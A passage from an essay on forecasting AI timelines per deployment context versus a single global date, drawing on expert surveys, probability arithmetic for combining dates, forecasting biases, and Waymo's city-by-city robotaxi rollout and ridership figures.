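# Forecasting AI timelines by deployment context or as a single global date

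## What an AI timeline predicts, and what counts as a deployment context

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or of influence on the world. The best-known timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. They usually give a single global date, one year for AI as a whole, which is easy to quote and compare with others. But people use AI in particular places under particular rules, such as a taxi service in one city, a breast screening programme in one region, or a research team inside an AI company. People disagree about whether forecasters should instead give a separate date for each of these.

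Some timelines are ranges of years. The American research organisation RAND (2025), working with the Centre for Future Generations, put the arrival of AGI between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. Other timelines attach a probability to a year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The most complete timelines are curves that show the probability that the event will have happened by each future year. The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%.

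Survey analysts have to build that curve from a few points. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked half the researchers how likely an event was by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked the other half for the years by which its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so even a survey median depends partly on the analyst's choices.

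A median date can also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and practised forecasters. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Shortening this to "AGI by 2050" leaves out the 80%. If the panel's medians are treated as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% (80% × 50%), and it reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

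People want timelines because preparation takes time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a research plan for Google DeepMind, treats it as plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. It therefore concentrates on methods that developers can quickly add to the way they already train models, over methods that might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. Governments have a similar problem, because they will be late if they start preparing only when jobs disappear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, notes that better unemployment insurance, retraining schemes and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work.

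### The usual targets

Forecasters define AGI in very different ways. RAND's 2025 study defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Shah and colleagues compare AI with the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Under LEAP's definition, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

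Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016, and forecasters often define it by a measurable threshold, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term used in surveys, as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues also give an older and much lower definition of HLMI, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which requires machines to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Anyone comparing two HLMI dates needs to check which definition the forecasters used. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which machines could take over every occupation, and the researchers in the 2023 survey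 put it 69 years later than HLMI.

Sarma and colleagues describe 2024 policy exercises in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### Capability, use and social change

These definitions describe different kinds of event, as well as setting different bars. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. "Capability existence" is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. "Operational deployment" is when that ability is part of widely used products or workflows. "Societal transformation onset" is when AI begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale.

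In their example, a researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist expects no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is dating a capability and the economist is dating a social change. Someone who split the difference and planned for 2037 would be using a date that predicts neither event.

HLMI belongs to the capability stage, since Grace and colleagues instructed respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Transformative AI belongs to the last stage, because it is defined by its effect on society. LEAP's AGI falls between capability and deployment, since a highly capable system that its developers kept private would meet the standard of Shah and colleagues but not LEAP's. The stages are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues had just separated them when they described FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the survey question on FAOL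 included the same instruction about feasibility as the one on HLMI. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

It is uncertain how far apart the stages will fall. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues cite both cases and warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold for AI, particularly if AI systems become able to help with their own deployment.

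Over the past eighteen months, the stages have moved at different speeds. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030; it reached 94% by September 2026. Forecasters with strong track records had expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion by July. Revenue is a rough measure of use, and is little guide to which kinds of work customers have handed over to AI. As most forecasters had predicted, large effects on GDP and employment had not appeared. Someone with a single date for "advanced AI" would have had trouble deciding whether these eighteen months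 put it ahead of schedule.

Different decisions also depend on different stages. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it, so Sarma and colleagues want demonstrated capability to trigger security measures. Labour policy can respond to job losses and wage changes as they appear, provided the means to respond are already in place. In their view, support for research and training should continue at a steady pace regardless of forecasts.

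### Deployment contexts

The three stages still treat AI as one thing that passes each milestone once. A finer division starts from the deployment context, or setting for short, which has five parts:

- the task, such as driving passengers or reading scans;
- the place, including local conditions such as weather, equipment and record-keeping;
- the degree of human supervision, from a person who approves every action to nobody watching;
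- the legal permission under which the system operates;
- the scale, since a trial in one clinic and a national service are very different achievements.

Suppose a screening programme uses software to read mammograms, and a radiologist checks every scan. The software may be useful even if it misses some tumours, because the radiologist will catch many of them. If the programme stopped using the radiologist but kept the same scans, clinics and number of patients, the software would need a much lower error rate before anyone should rely on it. It would therefore take longer to become good enough, perhaps by years.

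That date is the setting's capability date: the time when an AI system can first do the task to the standard that the setting requires. The adoption delay is the further time until AI reaches some stated level of real use there. For any one setting, then,

date of use = capability date + adoption delay.

A case for forecasting by setting can rest on either term of that sum, and the two versions need separate evidence.

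### Two claims about timing

The capability claim holds that AI becomes good enough at different times in different settings. Researchers expect such differences between tasks. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new home in 17 years and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years. Experiments with earlier models also suggest that AI's abilities vary by task. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial at the Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4 completed more tasks, and did them better, when the work was within the model's capabilities, but performed substantially worse when it was not. The trial's researchers called this unevenness a "jagged technological frontier".

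Sarma and colleagues argue, contrary to some critics, that AGI is a coherent thing to forecast if it means human expert level at all tasks, however uneven the progress. That seems right, but AI then meets the threshold only when it reaches expert level at the last task. An HLMI date is therefore a latest date for the capabilities it covers, and most of them could arrive long before. Progress towards the threshold is also hard to judge, because a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far away, depending on what remains.

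Forecasts that date tasks one by one can still be wrong, though. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. About three years earlier, the survey had put such results 27 years away. So the capability claim could be true even if forecasters remain poor at estimating the separate dates.

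The delay claim is that, once AI is good enough, the wait before people use it differs from setting to setting. It doesn't depend on the capability claim. One model could meet the standard in a law office, a hospital and a tax authority on the same day, and the three could still start to rely on it years apart. If only the delay claim were true, forecasters could keep one global capability date and add a different delay for each setting. They can't do this if the capability claim is also true, because the settings would then have no shared capability date.

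Four things can hold a system back between an impressive demonstration and ordinary use. The first is low reliability. This belongs to the capability date, because a system that fails too often has not yet met the setting's standard, but from outside it looks like slow adoption. In software work, the length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the required success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In December 2025 METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. But in April 2026 the longest tasks that any model completed 80% of the time took people an hour and a half, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model raised that to just over three hours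 in May. A taxi company or a hospital would need a success rate far above 80%.

Regulation and liability can prevent the use of a system that already works, since a regulator may have to approve it and somebody has to answer for the harm when it fails. Cost and supply matter most where AI needs hardware such as vehicles, robots or scanners, which manufacturers must build and buyers must find cheaper than the alternative. But software also has running costs, which is why LEAP included a price limit in its definition of AGI. The last source of delay is reorganising work, since employers may have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and rebuild procedures before a capable system saves them anything. Economists use the term "productivity J-curve" for the long period of investment that can come before the gains from a new general-purpose technology appear in the statistics.

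The opposing view is that one sufficiently general system could do the work in all these settings and help remove the obstacles to its own use. The important date would then be when that system arrives, and the differences between settings would soon become negligible.

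## The survey of AI researchers: two questions, two dates 69 years apart

People who quote an expert's global date usually assume that the expert had a definite event in mind. We can check this assumption against the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which one population forecast, in a single month, when machines would be able to do all human work and when they would be able to do particular tasks and jobs. The answers are now three years old and events have overtaken some of them, but they still show that a global date can be only loosely connected to the separate dates it should summarise.

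### How the survey worked

Grace and colleagues, who published their full results in 2025, tried to contact everyone who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. They had working email addresses for 18,459 people, offered them $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and got answers from 15% of them. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so people with strong opinions about AI risk had no obvious extra reason to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the project, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end.

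The sample was a little skewed. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others and were somewhat less likely to take part, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. But this can't explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, because Grace and colleagues assigned most questions at random. They had usable answers from 1,714 people on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

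They fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't always pass through all three points. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, while the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%. When he refitted everyone's answers with more flexible curves, the pooled result hardly changed, so this flaw matters less than it might seem.

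Averaging has a bigger effect on what the dates mean. Grace and colleagues took the mean probability for each year. If one researcher thinks HLMI is 90% likely by 2060 and another thinks it is 10% likely, the pooled curve is at 50% in 2060, although neither thinks the odds are even. Something similar happened with FAOL. When Adamczewski looked at the individual curves for 2080 and 2100, he found large clusters of researchers near 0% and near 100%. The pooled median of 2116 falls between these two groups, and perhaps few respondents expected a date near it.

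The survey also took place in 2016 and 2022, with nearly identical questions. The pooled dates were:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the median date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. The gap between the two dates was 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

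Papers that cite the survey rarely give both dates, so most of their readers don't learn about the gap. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Dates for single tasks and jobs

Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 individual tasks and collected around 250 estimates for each. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced AI labs could get it done within a year if it chose to. The surveyed researchers gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. These included building a website that takes payments, writing a song that experienced listeners couldn't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift, and folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes shop employee.

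Six tasks had longer forecasts. Besides the 17 years for house wiring and the 27 for a Millennium Prize problem, the researchers expected AI to need 12 years to work out the equations that govern a virtual world or to replicate a good machine-learning paper, 19 to conduct and write up a machine-learning study, and 22 to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. For whole occupations, they expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in about 12 years, retail salespeople slightly sooner, surgeons in more than 27 years, and AI researchers later still.

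The first of those six tasks that AI achieved was apparently the one with the longest forecast. Todd reports a Millennium Prize solution only three years into the forecast 27. The 22-year forecast for publishable theorems is harder to score, because the full question required a system to prove such theorems routinely and to think of them itself. AI's run of solved open problems in 2026 meets most of that description, but it isn't clear that AI thought of the theorems itself. Commercial models can now also do the software tasks on the list, such as building the payment site or fine-tuning another model, which the researchers had expected by about 2028. They had expected a robot to wire a house ten years before AI solved a Millennium problem. No robot is known to have done so, so they apparently had the order wrong as well as the dates.

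The respondents made a similar mistake about jobs. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last that machines could take over, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Most of them worked in computing, so they may have seen the difficulties of their own field more clearly than those of other fields, such as plumbing.

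Splitting a forecast into tasks lets people find out sooner that it was wrong, and where, though it doesn't make the forecast accurate. It is now clear that the researchers underestimated AI at mathematics. But their median date for HLMI is still 21 years away, and nothing that happens before then will settle whether it was a good forecast.

The task dates and the global date also moved differently between surveys. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the median moved one year earlier on average, while the HLMI median moved 13 years earlier. Long forecasts have more room to move than short ones, and most of the hardest tasks were new in 2023, but the repeated task expected to take longest, proving publishable theorems, barely moved. Since 2016, the HLMI date has moved 14 years earlier, while 15 of the 18 tasks that the researchers could compare had later dates in the newer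 surveys. The change in HLMI forecasts therefore didn't come from a matching change in views about the surveyed tasks.

### What the 69-year gap measures

Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring deployment, which encourages the natural reading that researchers expected machines to be capable of all human work by 2047 and employers to take another 69 years to use them. In their methods chapter, however, they list the 69-year gap as an effect of how the question was framed, although there they use the older wording from Müller and Bostrom's survey for HLMI.

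The questions support the second of these accounts, since respondents were told in both to think about feasibility, and neither question was about when anyone would use the machines. Respondents were also told in both to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The definitions differ mainly in that HLMI covers tasks and FAOL covers occupations.

An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the two events should fall close together. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't claim to know its cause. The gap also appears in the raw responses, so it doesn't come from how they pooled the answers. Among people who estimated when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

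Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this probably explains little of the gap. When Grace and colleagues fixed the years and asked for probabilities, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 10% chance within 50. If fear of disruption explained the whole difference, people answering the FAOL question would have had to see about an 80% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent automation, since 50% × 20% = 10%. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different people, but 80% seems far too pessimistic.

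Another difference is that the FAOL question came after questions about four occupations and a request to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made complete automation seem further off. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

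The researchers expected machines to be able to replace surgeons and AI researchers later than they expected HLMI, when machines could supposedly do everything that surgeons and AI researchers do. So part of the gap appeared when respondents thought about one demanding job, before anyone asked them about all jobs together. It did not appear for truck drivers or retail salespeople. Perhaps respondents think of a skilled occupation as more than the sum of its tasks, but the survey can't show whether this explanation is right.

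Smaller changes also had large effects. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. There is some reason to trust the HLMI answers more than the FAOL ones. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered while they worked in it, and projecting those rates forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But that method assumes steady progress, and a typical respondent had only five years of experience to extrapolate from.

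The 69-year gap is therefore poor evidence of a long delay between capability and use. A government that expected capable machines in 2047 and their full use in 2116 would be mistaking two answers to nearly the same question for the beginning and end of a process. The gap doesn't show that adoption will be quick, either. To measure the delay, forecasters would need to ask about capability and use separately, and specify where the machines must be used and how much use counts as adoption.

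Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. Using medians where Grace and colleagues used means, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends quoting this range and adding that a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 at 1% or less, while another quarter put it at 60% or more. This is less misleading than quoting 2047 alone, but it depends on both groups having had the same event in mind. If people who read "occupations" were thinking about physical work or adoption, 2073 combines forecasts of different things. Later surveys still have the problem of definitions. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for HLMI is 2030, but the term there covers only cognitive tasks.

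### Building one date from many

When Grace and colleagues projected progress in each research area, they noticed that no particular share of areas has to reach human level before AI as a whole does. Any attempt to combine separate dates into one has the same problem, even if every separate forecast is perfect.

Suppose there are four settings, with dates of use T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄. A global date might be any of the following:

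- the first date, min(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄), when AI is in use in at least one setting;
- the last date, max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄), when it is in use in all of them;
- a threshold date, when it is in use in a stated number of settings, or in settings that make up a stated share of all work.

HLMI and FAOL are both last dates, marking when machines could do every task or occupation, whether or not they are deployed. People who talk about the arrival of AI often mean something closer to a first date, such as when the first city gets driverless taxis that anyone can hail.

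Now suppose that, by some given year, the four settings have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 of having been reached. If they are independent, so that news about one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that AI has reached none of them is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 2%. The chance of at least one is therefore 98%. The chance of all four is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 3%. Adding up the combinations in between gives the other two figures in the middle column:

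| Settings reached by the given year | If independent | If in perfect step |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 98% | 90% |
| At least two | 73% | 60% |
| At least three | 26% | 30% |
| All four | 3% | 20% |

The right-hand column shows the chances if one thing, such as the general level of AI, determines all four dates. AI then always reaches the settings in order, from easiest to hardest. The chance that it has reached all four is therefore the chance that it has reached the hardest, 20%, and the chance that it has reached at least one is the chance that it has reached the easiest, 90%.

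The expected number of settings reached is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2 in both columns, but the spread around it is wider when the settings move together. AI then tends to arrive in several settings at once or be late in several at once. When the settings are independent, early arrivals in some tend to offset delays in others, so AI rarely reaches none or all four.

Real settings probably lie between these extremes. For example, AI progress might be equally likely to be fast or slow, with the four chances at 100%, 90%, 55% and 40% if it is fast, and 80%, 30%, 5% and zero if it is slow. Each setting's overall chance is unchanged, but the chance of all four is 10%, three times the figure for independence. The settings would be more closely correlated if one general model served all four, and less so if they had separate regulators or suppliers.

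A global date leaves out less when the settings move together. In the table, the difference between the chance that at least one setting has been reached and the chance that all four have is 95 percentage points if the settings are independent and 70 if they move in perfect step. The difference is still very large in the second case because some settings are harder than others. It would disappear only if the four moved in perfect step and were equally likely to have been reached, which would mean they all shared one date. Otherwise, anyone who gives a single year has to say whether it is for the first setting, the last, or some number in between.

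"Half" could mean half of the settings or half of the work. Suppose the four settings, from easiest to hardest, account for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the work. If they are independent, the chance that AI has reached at least half of the settings is 73%, but the chance that it has reached settings containing at least half of the work is only 34%. The figures differ because the two settings AI is most likely to have reached hold just 30% of the work between them. If the settings are perfectly correlated, the figures are 60% and 30%. In both cases, the claim that AI has probably reached half the economy is right if it refers to the number of settings but wrong if it refers to the amount of work.

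The same arithmetic shows a problem in the survey. The date for all settings can't be earlier than the date for any one of them, however the settings are connected. If they are perfectly connected, it equals the date for the slowest setting. Otherwise it is likely to be later, because any of several slow settings might turn out to be the last. Yet the researchers' date for HLMI is earlier than their date for replacing surgeons, so either the HLMI date was too early or the dates for single jobs were too late. For mathematics, at least, events suggest that the separate forecasts were too late.

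### Errors that come from splitting

Dividing a forecast into parts allows mistakes that a single question avoids. One is the multiple-stage fallacy, a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A forecaster lists the stages an event has to pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them, which makes the event look too unlikely. Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by Nate Silver, an American election forecaster. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Giving each stage about even odds put Trump's chance at roughly 2%, but he won the nomination.

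The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on success at all the earlier stages. People tend to judge each stage as things stand today. Take a diagnostic system that has to become accurate enough, succeed in a trial, win approval, persuade insurers to pay and persuade hospitals to buy it. Someone who gives each stage 60% gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 8%. But a system that has become accurate enough is more likely to succeed in its trial, and insurers are likely to pay for one that has succeeded in a trial and won approval. With conditional probabilities of 60%, 80%, 90%, 90% and 90%, the result is 35%. People may also leave out alternative routes, such as a hospital paying for the system without waiting for insurers, and they are often reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1, even when that is justified.

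This is a serious objection to some forecasts by setting, particularly those that divide the adoption delay into many hurdles. It applies much less to forecasts that give each setting its own date. Taxis in one city and mammograms in one region are not stages of a single event, so forecasters need to multiply their probabilities only if they want to know when AI will have reached both. Treating the two as independent would then be the same mistake. In the example of the four settings, that mistake turns what could be a 20% chance of reaching all of them into 3%. The remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as how likely AI is to have reached the other settings by that year if it has reached the hardest one.

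A forecaster can also take the objection too far. Some plans do require many separate pieces of luck, and a forecaster who raises every conditional probability towards 1 to avoid the fallacy will overestimate their chance of success.

Listing cases separately can also make their total too high. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described this unpacking effect in 1994 as part of support theory, their account of how people judge probabilities. For example, when people separately estimate the chances that a death is due to heart disease, cancer or other natural causes, their estimates add up to more than the chance they give for natural causes as a whole. Naming specific causes brings to mind possibilities that the general description leaves vague.

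In support theory, the judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s is the support, or strength of evidence, that comes to mind for each. Unpacking A into named cases can raise s(A) without any new evidence. Suppose you ask someone whether AI will replace most workers in at least one service industry by 2035, and they think of 2 units of support for it and 3 against. They will say 40%. If you then name four industries and each brings 1 unit of support to mind, s(A) rises to 4 and their answer becomes 4 / (4 + 3), or 57%. A long list of settings might therefore make an early first date look more likely than it is.

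It might also make a last date look too late, because a single slow setting is enough to delay that date. Respondents who have just thought about surgeons, AI researchers and the job that will be hardest to automate have several specific examples of work that might be automated late. This may partly explain the FAOL answers. Nobody has tested it, but Grace and colleagues could do so by asking a random half of respondents the FAOL question without the occupation questions before it.

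Forecasters can guard against unpacking in much the same way, by asking one group for the overall probability and another for the separate ones, then looking for contradictions. If the separate chances are 90%, 60%, 30% and 20%, the chance of at least one can't be below 90% and the chance of all four can't be above 20%, however the settings are connected. Within those limits, the combined estimates depend on how strongly forecasters think the settings are connected, and that judgment can improve with experience. If AI keeps reaching settings in clusters, with several early together or late together, forecasters should move their combined estimates away from those they would get by treating the settings as independent.

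## Self-driving taxis, opened city by city

Driverless taxis are a good test of whether AI arrives on one date or many, because people have forecast them for a long time and they are now on the road. The forecasts usually described a single event, but the taxis have reached one city, one kind of road and one airport at a time.

### Demonstrations and promises

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the way, while they worked the pedals. DARPA, the American military's research agency, later held races for vehicles with nobody aboard. No entrant got further than about seven miles in the 2004 desert race, but five vehicles finished a course of about 132 miles the next year. In the Urban Challenge of November 2007, the cars had to follow traffic rules on the streets of a closed air base, which they shared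 with other robots and human drivers. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course.

Google hired several engineers from these races and started its own project in 2009. The project became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. As other companies joined in, their leaders began to name dates:

- In September 2012 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years.
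- In August 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels or pedals in ride-hailing services in 2021.
- In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years.
- In April 2019 Elon Musk said that there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020.

Brin came closest to being right. In October 2020, three years after his deadline, Waymo let the public hail cars with nobody at the wheel in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Ford stopped funding its self-driving company in 2022, and Zimmer's and Musk's predictions have still not come true. This is partly because one small service was enough to fulfil Brin's forecast, whereas Zimmer's required driverless cars to take over most of a national business. Few people drew this distinction at the time, but in January 2018 the roboticist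 Rodney Brooks gave driverless taxis several dates for different conditions.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, sorts automation into six levels. A Level 0 car may give warnings or brake in an emergency, but a person drives it. Level 1 systems control either steering or speed, and Level 2 systems control both while a person watches the road. At Level 3 the system does the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so nobody has to be ready to take over, but it works only in certain conditions. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a competent human driver could.

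For SAE Levels 1 to 4, engineers define an operational design domain, which lists the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which the system is designed to work. This nearly describes a deployment context, since it covers the place and most details of the task, and the SAE level adds the degree of human supervision. Neither covers legal permission or scale. A company can have a Level 4 car that works in a city but have no right to charge for rides there, or have only ten cars.

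The level also gives little information without the domain. A shuttle that circles one car park on dry days and a taxi that covers all of Los Angeles may both be Level 4. The question "When will cars drive themselves?" could refer to the first Level 4 service or to Level 5, which mark a first date and a last date in the terms used earlier for combining dates.

### One company, many opening dates

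Waymo's record shows how far apart the dates can be even when the company and the task stay the same.

| Setting | When the public could first use it |
|---|---|
| Suburbs of Phoenix | October 2020 |
| Phoenix airport, by way of a nearby train station | December 2022 |
| San Francisco, without a waiting list | June 2024 |
| Los Angeles, without a waiting list | November 2024 |
| Freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco area | November 2025 |
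| San Francisco airport | January 2026 |
| Denver, where winters bring snow | September 2026 |

Airport service came later mostly because it required permission, since driving to a terminal is not much harder than driving through the city around it. Waymo negotiated with San Francisco's airport for years, and the first public rides there began three years after those at Phoenix's airport. On freeways, the main obstacle was reliability. Much of the driving is simple, but a mistake at 65 miles an hour can kill, and a car can't safely stop in its lane when it runs into trouble. Waymo carried employees on freeways for almost two years before it opened them to other riders.

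Weather may have mattered even more to the order of the cities. Phoenix has wide streets and little rain, and Waymo put off snowy cities until its cars had driven for years elsewhere. Denver's first winter with a public service has just begun, so there is little evidence yet about how well the cars will handle it.

Waymo's San Diego service opened in stages. In July 2026, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* that Waymo was about to remove the human supervisors from its cars there. California's Public Utilities Commission approved the service in mid-August (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Waymo began opening it to the public at the start of September and extended it north to La Jolla in late October. The August decision also covered Sacramento, where service had apparently still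 not started in October, so approval did not determine the start date there.

In some places, permission is the main obstacle. In January 2026, New York's governor proposed allowing driverless taxis in the state outside New York City, but withdrew the proposal a month later. Abroad, Waymo has to repeat much of its preparation. In Germany, it planned to start by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

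### How fast the service grew

Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with a public Waymo service in September 2026, and there were 15 by October. The number of weekly paid rides is a better measure of use:

| Month | Weekly paid rides | Doubling time since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 5 months |
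| April 2025 | 250,000 | 5 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 | unclear |

The first count comes from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and the next three appear in The Machine Herald's *Waymo Crosses 500,000 Weekly Paid Rides Across 10 U.S. Cities* (2026), which credits TechCrunch for the latest of them. Weekly rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, doubling about every seven months on average, but growth slowed and the last doubling took eleven months. eWeek had extrapolated the earlier growth and concluded that Waymo would more than likely reach a million rides a week by early 2026, but Waymo reached half that number.

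Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, set a target of more than a million rides a week by the end of 2026. The company had not met it by early December, and there is little sign that it will. The newest count, from the private research firm Sacra, is more than 500,000 rides a week with about 4,000 cars on November 4. That figure is a minimum, so ridership may have grown since March, but records from California suggest a limit. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from the state's data that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week there in September. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 2,100 cars in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas, according to figures reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). That is at most 170 rides per car per week. If all 4,000 cars nationwide were that busy,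 the total would still be only 680,000 rides a week.

A million rides a week would therefore take at least 6,000 cars, or 8,000 if the national total is close to 500,000. Waymo wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. It has also fallen behind on cities. When it raised $16 billion in February, it served six metropolitan areas and planned to enter more than 20 other cities that year, but by October it had added nine.

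More cars might not be enough, however. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 18% more miles in California than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and its cars had no rider aboard for 48% of those miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly distributed. It isn't clear from the data which of these happened. September's rides were up 50% from a year earlier, but only 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April.

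Waymo still provides only about 1% of ride-hailing trips in the United States, by a rough estimate. Lyft provided 828 million rides in 2024, nearly all in the United States and Canada, and it usually has between a quarter and a third of the American market. This implies a national total of very roughly 55 million rides a week, compared with Waymo's half a million. The median expert on LEAP expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030. To reach that level, the 1% share would have to double about every eleven months.

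Waymo's share of all driving is far smaller. Its cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in the second quarter of 2026, or 200 million a year at that rate. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, the figure used in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 16,000. Local effects can be large even when the national share is small. In Los Angeles, Uber and Lyft drivers have been working and earning less since Waymo arrived, according to data in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Waymo may not be the only cause, but a city government there would learn little about such effects from the national figure of 1%.

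### Other companies and other vehicles

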